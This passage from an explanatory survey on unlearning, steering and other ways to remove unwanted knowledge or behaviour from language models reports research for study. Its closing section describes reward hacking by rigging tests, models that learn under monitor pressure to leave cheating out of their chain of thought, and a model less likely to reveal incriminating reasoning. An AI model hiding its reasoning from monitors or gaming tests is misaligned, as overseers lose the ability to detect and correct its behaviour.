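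The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before. After GradDiff or training on wrong answers, less than 35% of that accuracy returned. Recently added facts may be easier to overwrite with further training. Many unlearning tests, including the ones with fictional authors, teach a model new facts and then remove them, so they probably make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

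*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data can bring back knowledge removed with RMU, which extends Ren and colleagues' finding to that method. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods that suppress outputs hold up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, while those that scramble representations do better against retraining on other material.

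### Copying the outputs into a new network

Imperfect training targets might explain these failures, so Lee and colleagues tested perfect ones. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and a second model, the oracle, on English only. The oracle's outputs were perfect targets for removing Korean because it had never seen any. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was almost zero.

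When they retrained both on Korean, the matched model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same oracle outputs, then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two matched models gave the same answers before retraining, but the first learned Korean faster because it had started with knowledge of the language.

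This also helps to settle whether quick relearning comes from entanglement or from knowledge that unlearning did not remove. The model that started from random weights had all the permitted knowledge and still relearned slowly. So at least for these two languages, and for a similar experiment that separated multiplication and division from addition and subtraction, the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

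Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They first suppress the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning. Then they distill the suppressed model, which means training a new network, the student, to reproduce that model's output probabilities. Because the student learns only from these outputs, it never acquires the suppressed ability.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so their cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

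θ(student) = (1 − α) θ(suppressed) + αβN

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0 the student is the suppressed model, and with both at 1 it is a fresh network. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise, and distillation then repairs the damage. More damage makes relearning slower but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

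Distillation also passes the first model's faults on to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the first model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and distilling the RMU model gave correspondingly worse results. UNDO makes forgetting durable, but it can't restore neighbouring knowledge that the first step destroyed.

UNDO also did less well on realistic material. Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 4.9% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they used too little distillation, since they trained on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training used. They measured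 the damage only with MMLU, which is a poor guide to damage to knowledge close to the target.

### Measuring the damage next door

Very few MMLU questions are about microbiology or computer security, so a model could lose most of what it knows about either and still get nearly the same score. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) therefore had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level questions in each field, on the same topics as the dangerous questions in WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They tested five unlearning methods on two models, including SimNPO, which treats the forget set as rejected answers in preference training, and ELM, which trains a model to stop writing like an expert on the subject.

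| Model | Method | Dangerous biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Safe questions nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.1% | 60.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 48% |

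RMU lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU, the usual measure of harm, by about one point, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions close to the dangerous topics by 51 points. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the model lost 84% of its score on the dangerous questions and 70% on the safe ones. Most of the loss on the safe questions did not show up even in a test of general biology.

In biology, every method that lowered the score on dangerous questions below 35% also lowered the score on safe questions below 50%. The knowledge was hardest to recover from Llama after RMU, but the model then did no better than guessing on the safe questions and scored 20 points lower on MMLU.

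The exact figures warrant caution. No expert checked the biology questions, although an expert did check the computer security questions, where the damage was often just as large. Two small models answered at least 98 of the 100 biology questions correctly before unlearning, so the questions may be easier than intended. Diamant and colleagues also chose their settings based on the dangerous questions and MMLU, and a developer who had tuned for the nearby questions might have done less harm.

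Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that much of the trouble comes from the training data. Forgetting has to cover every way of asking about a few facts, while retention has to cover everything else a model has learned, and no one can list either completely. If the examples don't show the boundary between what to forget and what to keep, the method may draw it in the wrong place.

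The dataset covers four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact is tested with three kinds of question. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming the shuttle. With paraphrases, each question has 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it. The facts the model should retain range from other Challenger flights to unrelated history.

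The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-3B the usual way, with direct questions about the disaster and a limited set of facts to keep. The table shows the share of facts that each model retained.

| Method | Disaster, direct questions | Direct and indirect | Any kind of question | Other facts about the shuttle | Disaster, any kind, after training on the fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% | – |
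| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% | 16% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

After RMU, the model could still give every fact about the Challenger disaster when asked the right way, but it could no longer answer any of the harmless questions about the shuttle. It had apparently learned to react to the name. Peleg and colleagues found that it scrambled any text containing the capitalized "Challenger" but did not react to lowercase "challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", it repeated the word "Answer" over and over. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, with forgotten terms acting as triggers that spoil answers to harmless questions.

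Training on the fuller data helped every method except RMU. With NPO, an older method related to SimNPO, the share of the facts left in the model fell from 96% to 12%. This is good evidence that errors near a boundary often come from gaps in the examples, and that developers can fix some of them by adding examples on both sides.

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to answer forgotten questions the way it already answers questions about things that don't exist, with a statement that it can't verify the information. It measures the remaining difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed ln 2, so the forget term is bounded, unlike in GradDiff. It also rescales that term during training so that neither forgetting nor retention dominates.

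After unlearning all four topics one by one, Llama still revealed 3% of the facts but gave no gibberish, whereas an earlier version of the method gave gibberish on 77% of questions about forgotten facts. Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy fell most on the nearest facts, from 44.0% to 38.7%, and the drop on these facts ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 points across three models. Judging from the percentages, this test had about 75 questions, so the drop amounts to between two and seven answers.

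These are the best results so far for small, clearly bounded topics, but whether the facts are gone is less certain. Peleg and colleagues tested for relearning by training the models further on the facts to keep, which is a less demanding test than retraining on some of the forgotten ones. A method can also do well on one topic and badly on another. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, GradDiff left Llama with none of the facts about the Challenger disaster but 76% of those about the Salem witch trials, which the researchers had picked as an isolated episode.

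Similar errors appear in image generators. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha et al., 2025) tested methods that make an image generator forget how to draw something. An erased object could return when the prompt named a more specific kind of it or combined it with other details. Erasing one concept also affected how the generator drew related ones, and attributes that the prompt gave to the erased object could appear on other objects in the picture. The return of erased objects corresponds to the indirect questions about Challenger, and the effect on related concepts corresponds to the lost facts about the shuttle.

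### Toxic language needs a different method

A model can have or lack knowledge of a procedure, whereas toxicity is more a way of using words that the model needs for other purposes. Atil and colleagues tested on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether the same objective could remove both. When they applied an RMU-like objective to toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

They then trained a probe at each of several layers to find the direction in the hidden representations that best separates toxic text from other text. The directions differed a lot from layer to layer, so pushing on one layer leaves most of the others alone. Their new objective acts on nine layers at once and minimises

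Σ(layers) (h · d)²

where h is the representation of a toxic text at its last token and d is the toxic direction at that layer. The sum is 0 when the representations no longer point along any of these directions. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%, with limited loss of general knowledge.

Their method for dangerous knowledge keeps RMU's basic design but compares only the directions of representations, not their lengths, and adjusts α automatically during training. They score methods by multiplying how much a model has forgotten by how much general ability it has kept. On this scale, an unmodified model scores 0.27 to 0.30 because it keeps all its ability. The new method did best on three models, scoring 0.33 to 0.43, but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1 8B because the model's general ability fell to the level of guessing. So the case for separate objectives is fairly strong for toxicity, but the dangerous-knowledge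 results mostly show how unpredictable unlearning still is.

### Corrupting the prompt

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues claimed that their method has nearly zero side effects, both on general subjects and on those closely related to the material to be forgotten. A classifier checks whether a prompt concerns that material. If it does, the program disturbs the numbers that represent the prompt before the model reads them, and the model answers as if it didn't know the subject. The researchers tested the method on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

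The low side effects are plausible because the weights never change. If the classifier doesn't flag a neighbouring question, the model answers exactly as the original would have. But this also means the knowledge is only suppressed, and anyone who runs the model without the classifier gets all of it back. The method is a filter on prompts that makes the model appear ignorant instead of having it refuse, and like any filter it misclassifies some prompts. The user gets the original answer in full if the classifier misses a prompt it should catch, and a confused answer with no explanation if it flags a harmless one.

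### Never learning it

A developer could avoid all this by leaving the material out of the training data. Deeb and Roger called that impractical at the scale of modern training, as did Lee and colleagues, but others have since done it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dual-use biology out of a training set and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

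The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times better than the methods applied after training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is much stronger evidence of removal than any unlearning method has produced. The results are weaker evidence about neighbouring knowledge, because unrelated abilities are the easiest to keep. A filter that discards whole documents also removes the harmless biology in them.

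Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a more modest effect. A classifier removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the resulting model's margin over random guessing on questions about them fell by 33%. Its scores on harmless tasks stayed about the same. The model could still answer some of the weapons questions, perhaps because the classifier missed some texts or because the model could work out answers from what remained.

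Filtering is vulnerable to labelling errors, since a person or program has to judge every document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which also involved Anthropic researchers, presents a method meant to reduce the effect of these errors. It reserves some of the network's parameters for the unwanted subject, such as biology. A training text labelled "biology" can change only those parameters, which the developers set to zero after training. Because the reserved parameters become good at biology, they can also absorb some of what unlabelled biology texts teach.

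When some labels were wrong, this method struck a better balance than filtering did between removing biology and keeping other knowledge in small models trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU. However, developers have to choose the subject to remove before training, and it isn't yet clear how well the method works in large models.

Leaving toxic text out of the training data may be a mistake. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on data with different shares of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before any intervention, but it also made the direction for toxicity in their hidden representations more distinct from other features. When the researchers suppressed that direction while the models ran, the models trained on some toxic text had a better balance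 of low toxicity and general ability than those trained on none.

This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because filtering works better for keeping out specific, hard-to-guess information than for preventing rudeness. Someone who has never read an insult can still be insulting, since the words are ordinary and the intention is easy to express, but a model that has never read a laboratory protocol has much more to work out.

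Even after perfect removal, a user or a search tool can put the missing information into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. Shumailov and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that a capable model can then behave as if it had never forgotten, so services would still need to filter content. This objection is weaker when the information is hard to find, since a person who already has it gains less from the model.

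A model may also infer removed knowledge from what remains. Deeb and Roger restricted their definition of removal to facts that nobody can guess, and the restriction matters more as models get better at reasoning. Other facts don't imply the founding year of the World Health Organization, so removing it need not remove anything else. But if a good chemist could work out a missing step in a synthesis, a model that reasons equally well could too, unless it also loses some of the chemistry.

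## Can a behaviour be removed by subtracting a direction inside the network?

Some methods represent an unwanted behaviour as a vector and literally subtract it from the network's weights, its hidden representations, or the scores it gives each possible next token. These methods look for the direction that corresponds to the behaviour, whereas the unlearning method RMU scrambles representations by pushing them in a random direction.

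### Subtracting a change in the weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, train a model further on examples of a behaviour and call the resulting change in its weights a task vector:

τ = θ(trained) − θ(original)

Adding τ to the original weights gives the trained model. Subtracting a multiple of it moves the weights the other way:

θ(new) = θ(original) − λτ

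To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they first made it much more toxic by training it on online comments with high toxicity scores. They then subtracted the task vector, scored 1,000 outputs for toxicity, and measured the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts a text, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
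| Training on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Training on harmless comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction removed five sixths of the toxic outputs and raised perplexity only slightly. Subtracting the random vector did nothing, so the direction matters. Gradient ascent made the model unusable. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that task vectors are safer because the training that produces them converges, but damage still accumulates when a developer subtracts one after another.

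Wikipedia text is very different from toxic comments, so this test gives little evidence about abilities close to the target. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting one task's vector hardly affects another task if the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for their image tasks were typically nearly at right angles, but less so for similar tasks, such as two sets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), subtracting one text-generation task from Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model, lowered the score on that task by 56% and on a less related task by 21%. The paper reports a 52% fall on a closely related task, but the scores it lists work out to a 42% fall.

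A vector trained on toxic comments also contains whatever else the model learned from those comments. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, compare several task vectors, identify the directions they share and subtract only the part unique to toxicity. Subtracting the whole vector lowered performance on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They report that subtracting only the unique part preserved this performance and reduced toxicity by 47% on the standard test ToxiGen.

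### Subtracting from the hidden representation

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden representation while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual way to find a direction. Researchers give the model examples that show a behaviour and examples that show its opposite, average the hidden representations of each group, and take the difference between the averages. Call this direction d, scaled to length 1. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use it on a representation h:

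- subtraction: h′ = h − c·d
- projection: h′ = h − (d · h)·d

Here c is a fixed strength, and d · h measures how far h points along d. Subtraction removes the same amount along d for every text, whereas projection removes all of h's component along d.

Suppose a hidden representation has only two coordinates and rudeness points along (1, 0). Bluntness points along (0.6, 0.8), because blunt texts are often a little rude. A blunt text at (3, 4) has a bluntness of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Projecting out rudeness moves it to (0, 4), where its bluntness is only 3.2. The model has lost 36% of the signal for bluntness, which nobody wanted to change. In general, projection multiplies the strength of any other concept by

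1 − cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. A concept at right angles to rudeness loses nothing, and one at 45° loses half.

Subtraction with c = 3 has the same effect on this text but works less well on others. A text with no rudeness at (0, 5) moves to (−3, 5), so the model may become ingratiating. A very rude text at (10, 0) only moves to (7, 0) and is still rude. Projection avoids both problems, but it stops later layers from using that direction to detect rudeness in a user's text. In real models, the direction itself can be unreliable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites concepts for which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

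### More concepts than dimensions

Overlap is common because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were rarely active at the same time, the networks arranged their directions as a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart and the others 144° apart. By the formula above, projecting out one feature would leave its two neighbours with 90% of their strength and the other two with 35%.

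Random directions overlap less in larger networks, which have more dimensions. The hidden representations of Qwen2.5-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so projecting out one random direction would weaken another by about 0.02% on average. Directions for related concepts aren't random, so removing one could weaken another more. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared this model's directions for a reckless character with its directions for writing style and found that they overlapped more than 100 times as much as random directions would.

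Overlap between directions still predicts side effects poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along about 50 behaviours each and had a separate model score the answers for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. A typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The best measure of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

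A developer can't conclude that a direction is safe to subtract just because it barely overlaps with the direction for refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that overlap and the actual effect on refusals. Part of the reason is that the overlap between two directions is the same both ways, but the side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The two-dimensional example also describes only the layer where someone intervenes, and later layers transform what is left.

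### Subtracting a bad model's scores

The third form works on token scores. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, train an "anti-expert" on bad text and an "expert" on good text, and combine them with the main model at every step:

new scores = z + α (z⁺ − z⁻)

The main model's scores are z, the expert's are z⁺ and the anti-expert's are z⁻. The corresponding probabilities are p, p⁺ and p⁻. The program multiplies each token's probability p by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales the results. If there is no expert, the main model takes its place, and the factor is (p/p⁻)^α.

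This can go wrong on harmless text. Suppose the main model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 5% of the time, while the anti-expert gives them 95% and 0.5%. With α = 2 and no expert, the weight of "Paris" becomes 0.9 × (0.9/0.95)², or about 0.81, and that of "Lyon" becomes 0.05 × (0.05/0.005)² = 5. "Lyon" is now about six times as likely as "Paris", only because the anti-expert gave more probability to the right answer and less to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues limit such errors by first discarding tokens to which the main model gives a low probability.

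They tested the method on GPT-2 Large by generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. They measured perplexity by scoring the continuations with a larger model.

| Version | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety of three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
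| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Main model with anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Main model with both | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Subtracting the anti-expert produced most of the reduction in toxicity, but doing this alone doubled the perplexity and made the text more repetitive. Adding the expert improved every measure. Both helper models had trained on comments from the same source, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, such as the general style of online comments. Damirchi and colleagues remove the shared part of task vectors for the same reason. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a version of the method that changes only the scores on which the toxic model differs most from the main one.

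### Why none of these excludes a set

None of the three forms achieves ideal subtraction. They change token scores by finite amounts, and the function that turns scores into probabilities never returns exactly 0, so a forbidden output stays possible unless the program separately discards unlikely tokens. The probabilities of permitted outputs also change by different factors, depending on how closely those outputs resemble the bad examples.

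Because these methods don't test whether a text is forbidden, developers don't have to define exactly which texts are. A new insult that appears on no list can become less likely along with the familiar ones. But developers can adjust only the strength of the steering, and a setting strong enough for the worst prompts may be too strong for ordinary ones. One solution is to steer only when a prompt seems to need it. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that this often works about as well as steering on every prompt and disturbs other behaviours less. However, it requires a filter to pick out those prompts, and the filter can make mistakes.

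### How many directions toxicity takes

Experiments on preference training had already suggested that no small set of neurons accounts for a model's toxicity. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Projecting Out the Malice* when they tried to subtract the toxicity. Switching off the 500 most toxic neuron vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. Combinations of the remaining vectors could still produce toxic text, and some apparently harmless vectors promoted obscenities when the network multiplied them by a negative number.

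Duan and colleagues therefore look for a set of toxic directions v₁ to vᵣ that many layers share, and project them all out of the weights W through which the layers write to the hidden representation:

W′ = (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − vᵣvᵣᵀ) W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, projecting out the chosen directions lowered the toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised perplexity from 10.60 to 11.38. Projecting out random directions gave a toxicity score of 0.462 and a perplexity of 13.83, so the chosen directions were related to toxicity.

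The same comparison includes a much simpler method, in which the model checks its own output. This method reached a toxicity score of 0.243 with a perplexity of 10.62. A company that runs the model itself may therefore gain nothing from editing the weights. The edit makes more sense for a model whose weights are public, since users can easily skip the check.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the model runs, or add it during further training and take it away afterwards.

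The second method, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Training on sycophantic data normally changes the weights to make the model more sycophantic. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, training should change the weights less, and most of the trait should disappear when the vector is removed.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on data that showed one of the traits raised that trait's score from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, the final scores were 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination, depending on the model. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

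Subtracting the vectors while the models ran brought both traits below 6%. But Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, which had much less of either trait to begin with, so the figures don't show which method works better. They also didn't measure MMLU for this method. The text stayed coherent except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where the coherence score fell to 40%.

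Preventative steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. In the smaller Qwen model, the hallucination vector cut the attack success rate from 72.3% to 4.4%, although it lowered hallucination only to 77%. Training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised the attack success rate in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, but results on a second safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single run.

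Adding a wanted character can work almost as well as subtracting an unwanted trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. In a Gemma model, the best roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built for that purpose, and in a Qwen model they reduced it 98% as much. The sceptic and the judge caused no errors on 16 factual questions, but the paper didn't test general ability more widely.

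### Blocking a concept during training

Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Concept ablation is meant to prevent it by projecting a concept out of the hidden representations throughout that training, so the model can't use the concept to fit the examples.

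Nadaf found the directions for a reckless character before training began. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious, and took the directions from the difference in activations. After ordinary training on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. Projecting out the directions during training brought the rate to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%.

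The narrow behaviour also disappeared, and the model's score for giving the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both results come from the same alignment scores, and anything that makes all the answers better aligned automatically lowers the narrow score, so the drop isn't independent evidence about the narrow task. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the disposition that the directions represent, in which case the projection can't separate the two.

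The intervention did much less after training. Projecting the directions out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar partial repair in Llama-3.3-70B, where steering towards honesty lowered the misaligned rate from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and to 20.8% with another. Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training, and none removed the disposition.

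During training, it matters whether the direction is added or subtracted. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad character while it trained raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the subtraction, which would be the reverse of preventative steering. They ran each version only once.

### Picking out single features

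A direction found by comparing two groups of texts may mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each hidden representation x as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, then rebuilds x from those features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the training objective as minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

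where x̂ is the rebuilt version and fᵢ is the activity of feature i. The second term keeps most features at zero. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) looks for features to suppress by discarding those that are often active on harmless biology and ranking the rest by their activity on text related to bioweapons.

Sparse autoencoders don't reliably separate features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the features that interfere most with others come out too weak or vanish. Clean separation would help most with these features.

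Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used features from a sparse autoencoder to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During training on bad advice or insecure code, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved past its original level in the harmful direction. For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty is

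λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity and z₀ is its activity in the original model. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1%.

So emergent misalignment can be prevented without losing the narrow behaviour, at least in this model. The penalty only limits how far the features move, whereas Nadaf's projection removes the directions, which may explain the different outcomes. But the misalignment came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer. Replacing the hidden representations at the blocked layer with the original model's removed it again, so the signal causing it was already present there. A new search at that layer found other features that could drive it. Training kept rewarding bad advice, and the misalignment was eventually displaced to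 features that the 20 penalties didn't cover. Penalising the new features too kept misalignment lower.

Suppressing features while a model runs can damage harmless answers, and the damage can grow quickly with strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) counted an output as intact if it repeated no five-token phrase and its vocabulary was varied enough. Suppressing one feature of Qwen3-1.7B at moderate strength left 89.6% of outputs to one set of prompts intact, but doubling the strength left only 29.2% intact. A standard detector of degenerate text flagged only 10.4% of those higher-strength outputs, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the damage. At the higher strength, suppressing any one of three features spoiled an explanation of how an engine works. Suppressing several features together at the moderate strength left 11.1% of outputs intact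 across all prompts.

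## Does suppressing one behaviour produce others?

Penalising 20 features inside a network eventually shifted misalignment to other features. The same could happen with visible behaviour, so that training a model to stop one undesired behaviour produces another.

Suppressing one behaviour could produce others in two ways. In displacement, something still rewards the suppressed behaviour, so training or an agent's own search favours a version that the penalty misses. In spread, changing one behaviour changes others because they are linked in the network, even though nothing rewards the new behaviour. Removing the reward would stop displacement but not spread.

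### Penalising what a model writes while it reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check this reasoning for signs of cheating. They may also want to use the monitor in training, lowering the reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat.

Such a penalty discourages the model from mentioning cheating but still leaves the cheating itself rewarded. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. It can rig the tests every time, but it can solve the problem honestly only 40% of the time. A penalty of 0.8 for mentioning the rigging lowers the reward for open cheating to 0.2, below the 0.4 that honest work earns on average. But silent cheating still earns 1 if it always works, and 0.7 on average if it works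 only 70% of the time because the model can't plan it in writing. In either case, training favours silent cheating over honest work. The penalty makes honest work the most rewarded option only if silent cheating succeeds less than 40% of the time, which is more likely on tasks where cheating takes a lot of planning.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model under this kind of pressure can leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and still misbehave. A developer who counted only flagged reasoning would see an improvement. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites their work as evidence that direct or indirect training pressure can change a chain of thought.

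OpenAI therefore had a policy against grading reasoning during training, but it later found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, where the programs that assigned rewards could see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm, and mentions that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models in the same way in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

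OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards. A score for how well monitors can read a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the score didn't change. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research mostly accepts the conclusion and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

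The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would reach 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over a very long training run, even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes, and the monitorability score wouldn't reflect the change. Redwood Research puts the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%. It also expects that the model's reasoning would still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, but developers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong.

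Experiments can't easily settle how much pressure is too much. OpenAI ran several in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and nearly all involved more affected samples than any released model had. The properties it measured changed little. However, the experiments didn't measure a model's readiness to mention a bad motive, which may change at a different speed from its confidence in its reasoning.

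Grading only the outputs doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. Redwood Research notes that training on outputs can also change the chain of thought. This is probably because the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may also avoid it in its reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, and the new models can learn to leave out the same things. Redwood Research suggests that either effect may matter more than the accidental grading did.

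*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes training models directly to produce informative reasoning. Its method rewards reasoning that preserves information about the output, concentrating on the least informative cases. It also penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. Without that penalty, a model could score well by changing its behaviour to suit its reasoning, or by giving ordinary phrases private meanings. The method substantially restored monitorability in test models with degraded reasoning, including some that had been trained under direct pressure from a monitor.

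OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The evidence for the second finding comes mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitors. OpenAI doesn't attribute this change to suppression, and the two models may differ in many ways, including the looped architecture that Fortune (2026) reports for Astra.

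### Agents with a task and a rule in the way

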